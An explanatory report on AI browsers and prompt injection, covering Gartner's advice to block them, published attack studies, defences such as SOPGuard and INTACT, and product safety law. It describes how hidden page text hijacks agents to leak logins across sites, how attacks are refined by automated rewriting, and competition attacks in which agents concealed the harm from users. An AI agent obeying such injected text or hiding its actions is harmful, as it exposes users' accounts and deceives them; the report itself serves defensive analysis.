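# When a specific category of AI product should be withheld until a security flaw is fixed

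## What does it mean to withhold one category of AI product?

An AI browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, with an AI agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. Consumer Reports lists intended uses such as booking a flight, summarising an inbox, and finding a gift and adding it to the cart. Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Atlas in October. The agents work inside websites where the user has already logged in, which makes them useful but also means that anyone who can mislead an agent may get into the user's accounts. Much of this risk comes from what AI browsers are designed to do, whichever company builds them, so some security specialists want to keep the whole category out of use until the problem is fixed.

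The technology research and advisory firm Gartner took that position in December 2025. In a note called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told heads of corporate security to block every AI browser "in the foreseeable future". They judged the products "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", according to a PCMag line quoted in APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*. A UK government agency issued a warning at about the same time.

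### Gartner's advice and its conditions

Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* reports that Gartner defined the category by two features. One is an "AI sidebar", which lets the user summarise, search, translate and otherwise work with a page through the developer's AI service. The other is an "agentic transaction capability", which lets the browser move around websites and complete tasks on them by itself, especially where the user has logged in. Because the definition is based on function, it covers more than start-ups' browsers. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met it, and that Google was hurrying to add agentic features to Chrome.

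Gartner's analysts complained that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their more specific worries. The sidebar can send company data to the developer's servers. The agent can visit a phishing site and give away a password, or reason badly and book the wrong flight. Employees can tell the browser to complete their mandatory cybersecurity training for them. The analysts also worried about indirect prompt injection, which Gartner called "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban*, 2025).

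Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the AI reads as data works as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through a page or a message rather than from the user's keyboard. Suppose someone asks an AI browser to compare three hotels. A guest review on one hotel's page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to open the user's email, find the latest login code, and paste it into the form below. A human reader never sees the instruction, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the page and may follow it. Because the browser is logged in to the user's email, this looks like the user opening a message. An AI browser works across all the open tabs, as Alex Lisle of the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender explained to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, while an ordinary browser keeps websites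 in different tabs apart.

In a jailbreak, which people often confuse with prompt injection, the user tricks a model into doing what its safeguards are meant to refuse. If the traveller tricked the same browser into forging a hotel receipt for an expenses claim, the victim would be the employer. In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the user, who did nothing wrong and may never find out.

Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they can adequately manage the risks, starting by assessing the AI services behind a given browser and deciding whether their security is acceptable. A company that approves a browser should still teach its staff that anything on the screen might go to the developer, so that nobody has sensitive material open while the sidebar is in use. According to Arnott, in *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*, a blog post for the security vendor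 Forcepoint, the note also contained steps for reducing the risk for organisations willing to take more of it. But organisations unwilling to take much risk "may need to block AI browsers for the longer term".

Probably few buyers could carry out the assessment. Will Tran of the security firm Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that vendors will not let customers audit a proprietary model's workings, its training data or the way it processes prompts. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, added that the terms of service for the model or the browser may change after the customer has approved them. Both men sell related services, but the point still seems right, because a buyer can do little more than read the vendor's documents and test the product from outside.

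There is no public sign that Gartner has revised the advice in 2026, though its notes go to clients, so a quiet update is possible. Its later publications are more about managing these tools than refusing them. In February, Mirolyubov and Watts, with Max Taggett, wrote a market guide to secure enterprise browsers, which companies use to control what employees' browsers may do. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that distributes the guide, quotes its forecast that 30% of enterprises will use such technology by 2029 to audit and control browser extensions. In June, Gartner (2026) listed securing AI agents "before they go rogue" among the first-day highlights of its security conference. Neither withdraws the advice to block these tools. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* page still cites that advice, though the company sells a managed alternative and so has an obvious reason to.

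### Hold, recall, withdrawal, ban, pause

The press called Gartner's advice a ban, a pause and a block, more or less interchangeably, but these measures differ in what they cover, how long they last and what ends them. The definitions below are working ones, and some of them differ from those in particular laws.

| Measure | What it covers | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Selling, offering or switching on a product or category | Temporarily | The product meets a stated condition |
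| Recall | Products already in users' hands | As long as it takes to reach them | Repair, replacement, refund, remote update or removal |
| Withdrawal | Further sale of a product already on the market; existing copies stay with their users | Often left open | The seller or regulator lets it back on sale, if ever |
| Ban | A product, category or use | Indefinitely | Whoever made the rule repeals it |
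| General pause | AI development or release at large, whatever the product | A set period, or until some broad condition holds | The date arrives, or the parties agree to resume |

A category here is a set of products from different makers, defined by what they do and what they can access. A hold's exit condition is a stated test that a product must pass for the hold to end.

By these definitions, Gartner recommended a buyer-side hold, because it asked employers to refuse the products but did not ask OpenAI or Perplexity to stop offering them. The exit condition, "until the risks can be adequately managed", is weak because it includes no test, so each company has to judge for itself what is adequate. The problem is worse because the analysts based their recommendation partly on "other potential risks that are yet to be discovered", according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise,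 warns Gartner*, an extract from a Computerworld report. No product can pass a test for a risk that nobody has described, so a hold based on unknown risks can gradually become a ban without anyone deciding that it should.

A hold also comes late for products that people already have. According to figures from the security firm Cyberhaven in the same report, 27.7% of organisations already had at least one user who had installed Atlas in October 2025, the month it came out. The share was 67% among technology companies and 40% in finance. To block AI browsers, organisations with Atlas installed had to deal with existing copies as well as prevent new ones, and dealing with existing copies is closer to a recall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has called for a recall of AI agents, a much wider category than browsers.

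Websites can refuse AI agents too. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now block them from customer accounts and cite security, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. The blocks look alike from outside, but Yelp's ends with payment, and better security would not lift it. Asking what would end a refusal is therefore a fairly good way to tell whether it is about security.

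### One product, a category, or a model underneath

How much to withhold depends on where the flaw is. Palo Alto Networks found that a browser extension could hijack the side panel of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in Chrome. That flaw is in one product, which Google can repair, so it is no reason to remove a different AI browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, from a laptop.

A flaw that a whole category shares is harder to deal with, because action against a single maker may just send its users to a rival with the same weakness. Prompt injection looks like a flaw of this kind, but products differ in how exposed they are. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven popular AI browsers and found four vulnerable. That is too many to blame on one team's mistake. But if the other three withstood the same attacks, withholding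 all seven needs further justification, such as evidence that slightly different attacks would have worked on those three as well.

The flaw may also be in a model that many products use. Action then has to apply to the model itself, which affects every product built on it, including those that never open a web page. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was action at this level.

Security Boulevard objects to Gartner's focus on browsers because prompt injection threatens every AI agent, and agents are now inside Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom. It argues that "blocking the browser addresses the symptom while ignoring the disease". Any product built on a model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data does have this weakness, but the harm depends on what the product can reach. An agent that only summarises a document chosen by the user can expose little. An AI browser reads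 text from any stranger with a website while it has access to the user's email and bank accounts, which is a reason to treat AI browsers separately. An assistant that can both read incoming email and send it combines untrusted text and access in much the same way, so anyone who withheld Comet and Atlas but not such an assistant would need to explain why.

### Security flaws and behaviour faults

Gartner's list of worries mixes security flaws, behaviour faults and misuse. A security flaw lets an attacker exploit the system. Examples are prompt injection and the agent's tendency to type a password into a phishing site. A behaviour fault causes harm without an attacker, as when the agent books the wrong flight. An employee who has the agent complete compulsory training is misusing a tool that works. Behaviour faults are fairly common. AI agents were still not very good at browsing on their own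 in September 2026, according to *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026).

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because a failure rate that is tolerable for accidents may be intolerable for attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes an error in one task out of 200. Someone who gives it ten tasks a week will see an error about every twenty weeks, and most of those errors will be only a nuisance. Now suppose that a line of hidden text takes control of the agent one time in 200. An attacker who gets 20,000 agents to read that line can expect to hijack about 100 of them and choose what they do next. The attacker can also reword the line until it works more often. Tests on ordinary tasks therefore cannot establish that a product is secure.

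Users notice a wrong booking, complain, and perhaps stop using the product. Thurrott expected many people to give up on the early AI browsers because they automated tasks so poorly. But a hijacked agent can fill in forms and send personal information "without the user being aware", as Dan Pinto of the device-identification company Fingerprint told TechNewsWorld. Customers can't respond to a failure they don't notice, which is probably the best reason for someone else to intervene.

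For behaviour faults, the appropriate remedies are better accuracy, a confirmation step before anything expensive, and a way to undo mistakes. A hold may still make sense where the possible harm is grave, but it would be excessive for a misbooked flight. A security flaw calls for testing by people who are actively trying to break the product, and the case for a hold is stronger while they keep succeeding. Some measures help with both kinds of fault. For example, blocking an agent from making payments prevents it from wasting the company's money by mistake or sending it to a thief. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs who are building guardrails so that agents with too many privileges do not cause unintended harm.

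### "Until it is fixed"

Fixing a security flaw has a reasonably clear meaning for ordinary software. Someone finds a flaw, such as a program that fails to check the length of its input. The maker changes the code, reruns the attack to confirm that it now fails, and ships a new numbered version. Other flaws surely remain, and patches sometimes fail, but this flaw is fixed, and anyone can check which version is on a machine.

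Prompt injection has no such line of code to correct. The model learned from examples how to respond to text, and the same ability lets it follow a user's request or a stranger's. A maker can train it on known attacks and add filters, which will stop many attempts, but a new wording may get through where the old one failed. Afterwards, the maker can truthfully report only that the attacks the testers tried succeed less often. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place, does not go to zero. Gartner's analysts thought it would take "years, not months" even to understand the risks, and that it was unlikely anyone would eliminate all of them.

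A later change to the model can also undo the fix. An AI browser depends on a model that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change that model overnight. Improvements can reach every user at once, but a test result only describes the product as it was on the day of the test, and customers may have no version number by which to notice a change.

If "fixed" means that no prompt injection ever works, a hold on AI browsers may well never end, and calling it a ban would be more honest. The workable alternative is to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, under what kind of attack and with what access to the user's accounts, and to retest whenever the product changes.

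## What is the security flaw in AI browsers, and can it be fixed?

Ordinary browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, a rule from 1995 that stops one site from reading or acting on another. It protects a bank account open in one tab from a dubious page open in the next. AI browsers weaken this protection because the agent can read both pages and carry information between them.

AI browsers are dangerous because of prompt injection, which nobody has found a way to eliminate. Engineers can restrict what the agent can access and do, but so far that has meant either fewer features or more requests for the user's approval.

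### How an agent carries data between sites

An origin is the scheme (http or https), host name and port number of a web address. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two pages share an origin only if all three match, so even the http and https versions of one page have different origins. When a script on one page requests data from another, the browser compares the two origins and blocks the request if they differ. The same check applies when one page is embedded in another in a frame, as advertisements often are.

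The policy does not restrict people. A user can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form on another site, and the browser treats this as the user's decision. An AI agent is software that can act while nobody is watching, like a script, but the browser gives it roughly the access of a person.

In general terms, an attack goes like this:

1. The user opens a page that contains an attacker's text. Private content from another site is in a frame on the same page, or the agent read it earlier in the session and still has it in its history.
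2. The user asks for something harmless, such as a summary or a reply to a comment.
3. The agent reads the attacker's text along with everything else, and the model treats it as part of the task.
4. The agent writes the private content into a form or comment box that the attacker can read.

No script has crossed from one site to another, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block. The safety of the user's data then depends only on how well the model resists prompt injection.

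### What seven browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products on a common set of test pages in January and February 2026 for their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They asked each agent to do tasks such as summarising pages, reading what the user had typed and filling in text boxes, and recorded what it did. They wanted to know what a successful attack could reach, rather than to write clever attacks, which other researchers had already done.

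| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Followed instructions on the test page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
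| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. They made a page steal text from another site's frame embedded in it, and then made a small frame, of the kind an advertiser might control, steal text from the page around it. Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across sites and type into pages, so a working injection would have had much the same effect on them. Their models refused the simple instructions the researchers tried, but better wording might have succeeded.

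Edge, Brave and Firefox were safer because their agents could do less. When the user presses a summarise button, Firefox gives its model the text of the main page and leaves out any frames. An attacker who hijacked that assistant could probably do little more than spoil the summary.

Priyadarshini's count of four vulnerable browsers out of seven appears to come from this study. In these tests, the agents in the other three could not act on pages at all, so the count does not show that those browsers resisted an attack. If an AI browser is one whose agent can act on pages as well as read them, only four of the seven products qualified in early 2026, and all four met the conditions for an attack. The flaw therefore looks more like a property of the category than the raw count suggests.

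The study also found problems beyond frames. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a web page, even in a frame from another site, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner singled it out for particular caution on their project page. Chat memory is another risk, because an agent that once read a phishing page might later give the user the phisher's phone number as the bank's, even without a prompt injection.

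"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's news release, which adds that they "may get there in time". The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the project page only advises caution. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones. But the researchers published their prompts and test pages, so anyone can repeat the tests.

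The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully. The accounts of the others conflict:

- According to the news release, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.
- According to the project page, OpenAI and Firefox declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. Firefox appears twice and Perplexity not at all, so this is probably a slip.
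- According to the paper, only OpenAI declined, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied.

OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had not shown an end-to-end prompt injection attack. This has some merit, because in the test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user's request told the agent to do what the page said, and few real victims would ask for that.

### How often attacks succeed

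A few months later, Wang and colleagues ran tests in which the user makes only harmless requests. Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of site that hold private information, such as banks, airlines and pharmacies, with five places where strangers can post or collect text (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Nearly all the pages were imitations, so no real data was at risk. In each run, the user asks the agent to do a task on the private site and then another on the public one. The public page contains an attacker's text asking for the private details. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the details the attacker wanted.

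Across all the published results added together, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so changing the model made little difference. Each pairing of sites had only three runs, because someone had to operate these two products by hand, so the rate for any single pairing is unreliable. But the totals are much too high to be explained by a few unlucky runs, and they largely answer OpenAI's objection.

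The researchers could automate BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and ran it 100 times for each pair of sites. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, the leak rate was 3% when the agent went from a recruitment site to Reddit, but 100% for nearly every pair that ended at Google Forms. This may be because a request for personal details looks normal on a form.

The researchers wrote the text behind these results by hand. They then had another model rewrite it repeatedly and keep the versions that came closest to working. For trips from an insurance site to Reddit, the leak rate rose from 7% to 53%.

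BrowserOS also leaked data with no attacker involved. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the agent to summarise the page in a text box on that page, the frame's private content ended up in the box every time. Whether this counts as a leak is partly a matter of definition, since the user asked for everything on the page but may not realise that part of it comes from another site. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained an attack.

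A public competition produced much lower figures. In the competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The scenarios covered office tools, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a 0.5% attack success rate, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. On computer-operation tasks, which are the closest to what an AI browser does, the rates were 1.1% and 16.2%.

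The 0.5% figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including beginners' first drafts, so it is not a user's chance of being hijacked on meeting an attack. Real attackers can discard their failures and reuse whatever works. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time when the organisers reran them on the same model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

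The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them weaker. The competition measures how much work it takes to find an attack, while SOPBench measures what happens when an agent that has just handled private data encounters a prepared one. So neither the 0.5% nor the 66% for Atlas in SOPBench estimates how often real users would be harmed.

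Models improved somewhat between generations. The organisers replayed 2,679 previously successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% worked, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the newer model. The 13 competition models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

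### Which vendors fixed what

LayerX, a browser security company, published a test in June 2026 that shows how differently vendors respond to the same report. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. Once an agent had accepted the puzzle's rules, the page instructed it to fetch login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six tools tested copied and handed over the credentials. The credentials were harmless test data in a plain text file, and LayerX did not publish a success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

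LayerX gives this account of what the vendors did:

| Tool | Date of report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |

LayerX has a commercial interest in the matter because its website, where Noa (2026) described the attack in *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft*, also advertises protection for browsers. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported the same outcomes based on LayerX's account and had asked the vendors for comment.

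Even OpenAI's fix addressed only one trick. In the same month as LayerX's table, Wang and colleagues reported that Atlas leaked data in about two-thirds of their runs. Closed vulnerability reports are therefore poor evidence of progress towards ending a hold.

New demonstrations kept appearing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through Claude for Chrome. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) described an attack that affected the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*. However, BragJack depends on a malicious browser extension, which requires more of the attacker than hiding text on a page.

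OpenAI announced in July that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. It gave no security reason, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the closure to OpenAI cutting side projects as it competes with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the agent's abilities were moving to the ChatGPT desktop app, with a ChatGPT extension for people who want help inside Chrome. The app adds support for multiple tabs, downloads and account logins. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas in Agent Mode could not read other tabs, so the replacement may well have access to more than Atlas did. The Atlas results do not automatically apply to the replacement, which would need to be tested separately.

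Comet remains available, but Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Perplexity put Comet's browser control behind paid credits in September. That may reduce the number of people exposed, although security does not seem to have been the motive. Claude in Chrome has passed seven million downloads, according to the newsletter *open sesame*.

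### Whether a fix is possible

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also acknowledged that Atlas's agent mode increases the risk by giving attackers more to target, according to CyberGuy's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The browser maker Brave had already warned that all AI browsers are open to indirect prompt injection (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's admission is more persuasive because it goes against the company's commercial interest, whereas Brave sells a competing product.

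The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view that month, warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. It contrasted the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives both as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them, so the agency advised developers to focus on making attacks less likely and less damaging.

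OpenAI's comparison with scams is fair, but it understates the problem. A con artist has to fool people one at a time, and people differ, whereas many copies of an agent run on the same model, so wording that works on one will often work on the rest. In the competition, a single template telling the agent it was inside a simulation succeeded, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

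Filters that look for hostile text have not solved the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on clean and hostile pages, and none was good at both catching attacks and letting clean pages through. One, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages.

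A more promising approach is to assume that someone will hijack the model and to limit what the agent can then do. Wang and colleagues built a system of this kind, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. Whenever the agent reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the site it came from. Any summary the agent writes inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin, and if they differ, it stops and asks the user. With SOPGuard switched on, the leak rate in SOPBench fell to zero. BrowserOS did about as well as before on ordinary tasks and took 2% to 6% longer.

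The zero is striking, but it excludes any transfer the user approves, so someone who clicks "Approve" out of habit can still lose the data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings and grew careless when they saw too many. SOPGuard also relies on a language model to work out which sources a summary drew on, and an attacker can try to mislead it. When the researchers tried this, the leak rate rose only slightly, though they accept that stronger attacks may exist. As they describe it, SOPGuard checks the text an agent types, so a hijacked agent that only clicks "Delete" would presumably get past it.

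*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes a different restriction, called INTACT. An ordinary agent gives its model the whole page at once, so a sentence in an advertisement can affect what the agent does with the checkout button. INTACT shows the model one element at a time and allows only what that element can do in a normal browser. A heading that is not a link cannot trigger a click, regardless of its text. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything an outside party put on the page. On 1,091 real web pages with attacks added, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional design. The attacks that got through INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower.

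INTACT does not cover attacks that span several pages or come from a site's own operator. It therefore does not cover LayerX's puzzle, which was on a page the attacker controlled and led the agent on to GitHub. SOPGuard is designed to track data as it moves from one site to another. A browser might combine the two, but its users would then get approval requests from both.

Some vendors already limit which sites their agents can reach. Google's Chrome tries to restrict the agent to sites related to its task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites are related. Iqbal points out that Chrome treats content that an outside company's script writes into the main page as the site's own, so that content passes Chrome's check. Anthropic blocks its Chrome extension from some sensitive kinds of site, such as banks. This is crude, but it does not depend on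 the model's judgement of a page's content. The drawback is that users cannot get help with banking.

OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre doubt that anyone can make a model immune to hostile text, but SOPGuard and INTACT do not require that. The University of Washington said in an April news release that there was no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' abilities. SOPGuard has since weakened that claim, at least for data moving between sites in one open-source browser. A complete fix is therefore unlikely, but it looks feasible to greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can do, and a vendor that has not tried to do so cannot use the claim that prompt injection is unsolvable as an excuse.

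### Demonstrations and real victims

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far on their own accounts or on test data. Reports often leave this unclear. Iqbal writes that attacks are "already manifesting in practice" and cites hidden instructions in Reddit posts that led agents to leak login codes and card numbers. But one of the sources for this, Brave's research on Comet, was a demonstration. Researchers had also sent Comet to the fake Walmart shop where it bought an Apple Watch, in some runs without asking for confirmation.

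The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists LayerX's test in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) credits the technique to LayerX and the University of Washington together, apparently merging two separate studies. Such entries record laboratory work, so a count of them would not measure actual harm. In November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* on a case that does involve real users, but it concerns whether a setting for access to browsing history worked, not hijacking.

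There is better evidence that people are attempting these attacks. Iqbal cites two sources for injections aimed at AI agents on live websites, outside any test, but this doesn't establish how many agents followed the injected instructions or whether anyone lost money. It is therefore uncertain how much harm AI browsers have done to real users. The high success rates in tests can't settle this, because harm also depends on how often users encounter a working attack.

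A lack of confirmed victims would be only weak reassurance, because most of the competition's scenarios required the agent to hide the attack from its user, and participants succeeded thousands of times.

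## When do product safety laws take a product off sale?

Product safety laws in the United States and Europe let regulators act before anyone is hurt, so a lack of confirmed victims would not by itself stop them from acting against AI browsers. The bigger obstacle is that most of these laws deal with injury and death, whereas the main harm from a hijacked browser is the loss of data and money. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest exception, but most of it does not apply until December 2027.

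### The American test for consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can act against most household goods that present a "substantial product hazard". Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, a product meets this test if it breaks a mandatory safety rule in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A product that breaks no rule can still meet the test if it has a defect that creates such a risk. The law names three factors and leaves room for others:

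- **Pattern of defect.** The CPSC looks at where the defect comes from, such as the design, the materials or the instructions, and at the conditions in which it shows itself.
- **Number of defective products sold.** Even one can be enough if the possible injury is serious or likely.
- **Severity of the risk.** A risk is severe if the injury would be serious, if it is likely, or both. The CPSC considers reported injuries, foreseeable misuse and whether the users are, for example, children.

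These explanations come from the CPSC (2019) regulations, under which any one of the factors could be enough. Under the same regulations, companies should not wait for a serious injury before reporting a dangerous product.

A product can be defective even if the factory made it exactly as intended. The regulations give the example of a kite made of conductive material. The material makes the kite prettier but could electrocute someone if the kite touches a power line, so the design is defective. A sharp knife is not defective, because it has to be sharp to be useful.

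The CPSC also considers how obvious a risk is and whether warnings are adequate. An AI browser's risk is less obvious than the knife's, because nobody can see white text on a white background. The browser's maker would still compare it to the knife, since an agent that could not read pages and act on them would be pointless. But companies deciding whether a risk is unreasonable must also consider alternative designs. One possible alternative is SOPGuard, which checks where text came from before an agent types it into a page.

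If the CPSC finds a substantial product hazard, it can order a company to stop distributing the product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. It must normally offer a hearing first, though it can ask a court to stop sales in the meantime. It does not have to show that the benefits of a recall exceed the costs. When it reviews whether a company's plan for correcting the hazard is working, it must consider whether the repair changes what the product is meant to do. This would matter for an AI browser if the repair made it safe only by removing most of its agent's abilities.

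The CPSC would probably have no case against an AI browser. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" sold or supplied to consumers. Software inside a heater is part of the heater, but it is unsettled whether a downloaded program counts as an article. A more serious problem is that the Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The regulations' examples are all bodily, such as burns, fractures and amputations, and when the CPSC announced a hearing on internet-connected products in 2018, it excluded data security and privacy. An emptied bank account therefore doesn't meet the definition. A hidden instruction that made an agent switch on someone's oven would come closer, but most critics of AI browsers are worried about other harms.

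### The hold on hoverboards

However, the CPSC has imposed something close to a hold on one whole category, hoverboards. These two-wheeled, self-balancing electric scooters were a popular present at Christmas 2015. Between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, the CPSC received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states. The fires caused more than $2 million in damage and destroyed two homes and a car.

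On 18 February 2016, Robert Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to hoverboard manufacturers, importers and retailers. He urged them to make sure that every board met UL 2272, the testing company Underwriters Laboratories' new standard for hoverboard electrical systems, and that the batteries passed an existing transport test. His staff would consider any board that did not meet these criteria defective, and might have it seized at the border or seek a recall if it was already in the country.

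No hoverboard on the market met the UL standard at the time, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016). The letter therefore applied to every board on sale and set the same condition for all of them to return to the market. Tom's Guide's *All Hoverboards in U.S. 'Defective,' Says Gov't Agency* reported that the CPSC was asking companies to take the boards off the US market until they had UL certification.

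The letter had less legal force than it seems, because UL 2272 was a voluntary standard and the letter was a warning from staff rather than an order from the commissioners. Some sellers evidently kept selling the boards, since the recall that followed in July covered boards sold as late as May 2016.

That recall involved about 501,000 boards from ten companies, according to the CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). By then, the CPSC knew of at least 99 incidents in which batteries had overheated, smoked, caught fire or exploded. The Swagway X1 accounted for 267,000 of the boards. Its maker offered a free repair, while other companies offered replacements or refunds. ABC News' *CPSC recalling more than 500,000 hoverboards due to fire hazard* (2016) reported that the CPSC's chairman blamed fundamental design flaws in all the recalled boards.

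The hoverboard recall came after more than 60 CPSC investigations, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA, KID, CU, PC, U.S. PIRG and NCHR Applaud CPSC's Hoverboard Recall* (2016). Universities and airlines had already banned the boards, much as some employers now block AI browsers. The CPSC also persuaded the Chinese online marketplace company Alibaba to require safety certificates from outside sellers.

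The hold seems to have helped, though fires continued. In a second letter, Howell's successor, Robert Kaye (2018), counted 283 fires and overheating incidents between December 2015 and early February 2018. Subtracting the first 52 leaves 231 over almost two years, about half the earlier daily rate. The comparison is rough because the later count includes overheating without fire and the number of boards in use must have changed. Kaye wrote that the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not meet the standard. One of those boards was blamed for a house fire in Pennsylvania that killed two children in March 2017, more than a year after the first letter.

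The CPSC was willing to accept some residual risk. Its advice to consumers says that even a hoverboard that meets UL 2272 might overheat or catch fire.

In another respect, the hoverboard case was much easier. The fault was in the electrical system, which a laboratory could test, and a board that passed would not suddenly change. The CPSC could also cite an existing standard, UL 2272, in its letter. A regulator writing a similar letter about prompt injection today would have no comparable standard to cite.

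### Cars and the Jeep recall

American law on car safety is also about bodily harm, but regulators have applied it to hacking. It requires a recall for safety defects, which in practice means defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in one. The government does not have to wait for casualties. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could start engine fires, a federal appeals court held that the law's purpose is to prevent serious injuries before they happen. Dealers may not deliver a new car covered by a recall until it is repaired, so a recall of cars on the road also holds back unsold ones.

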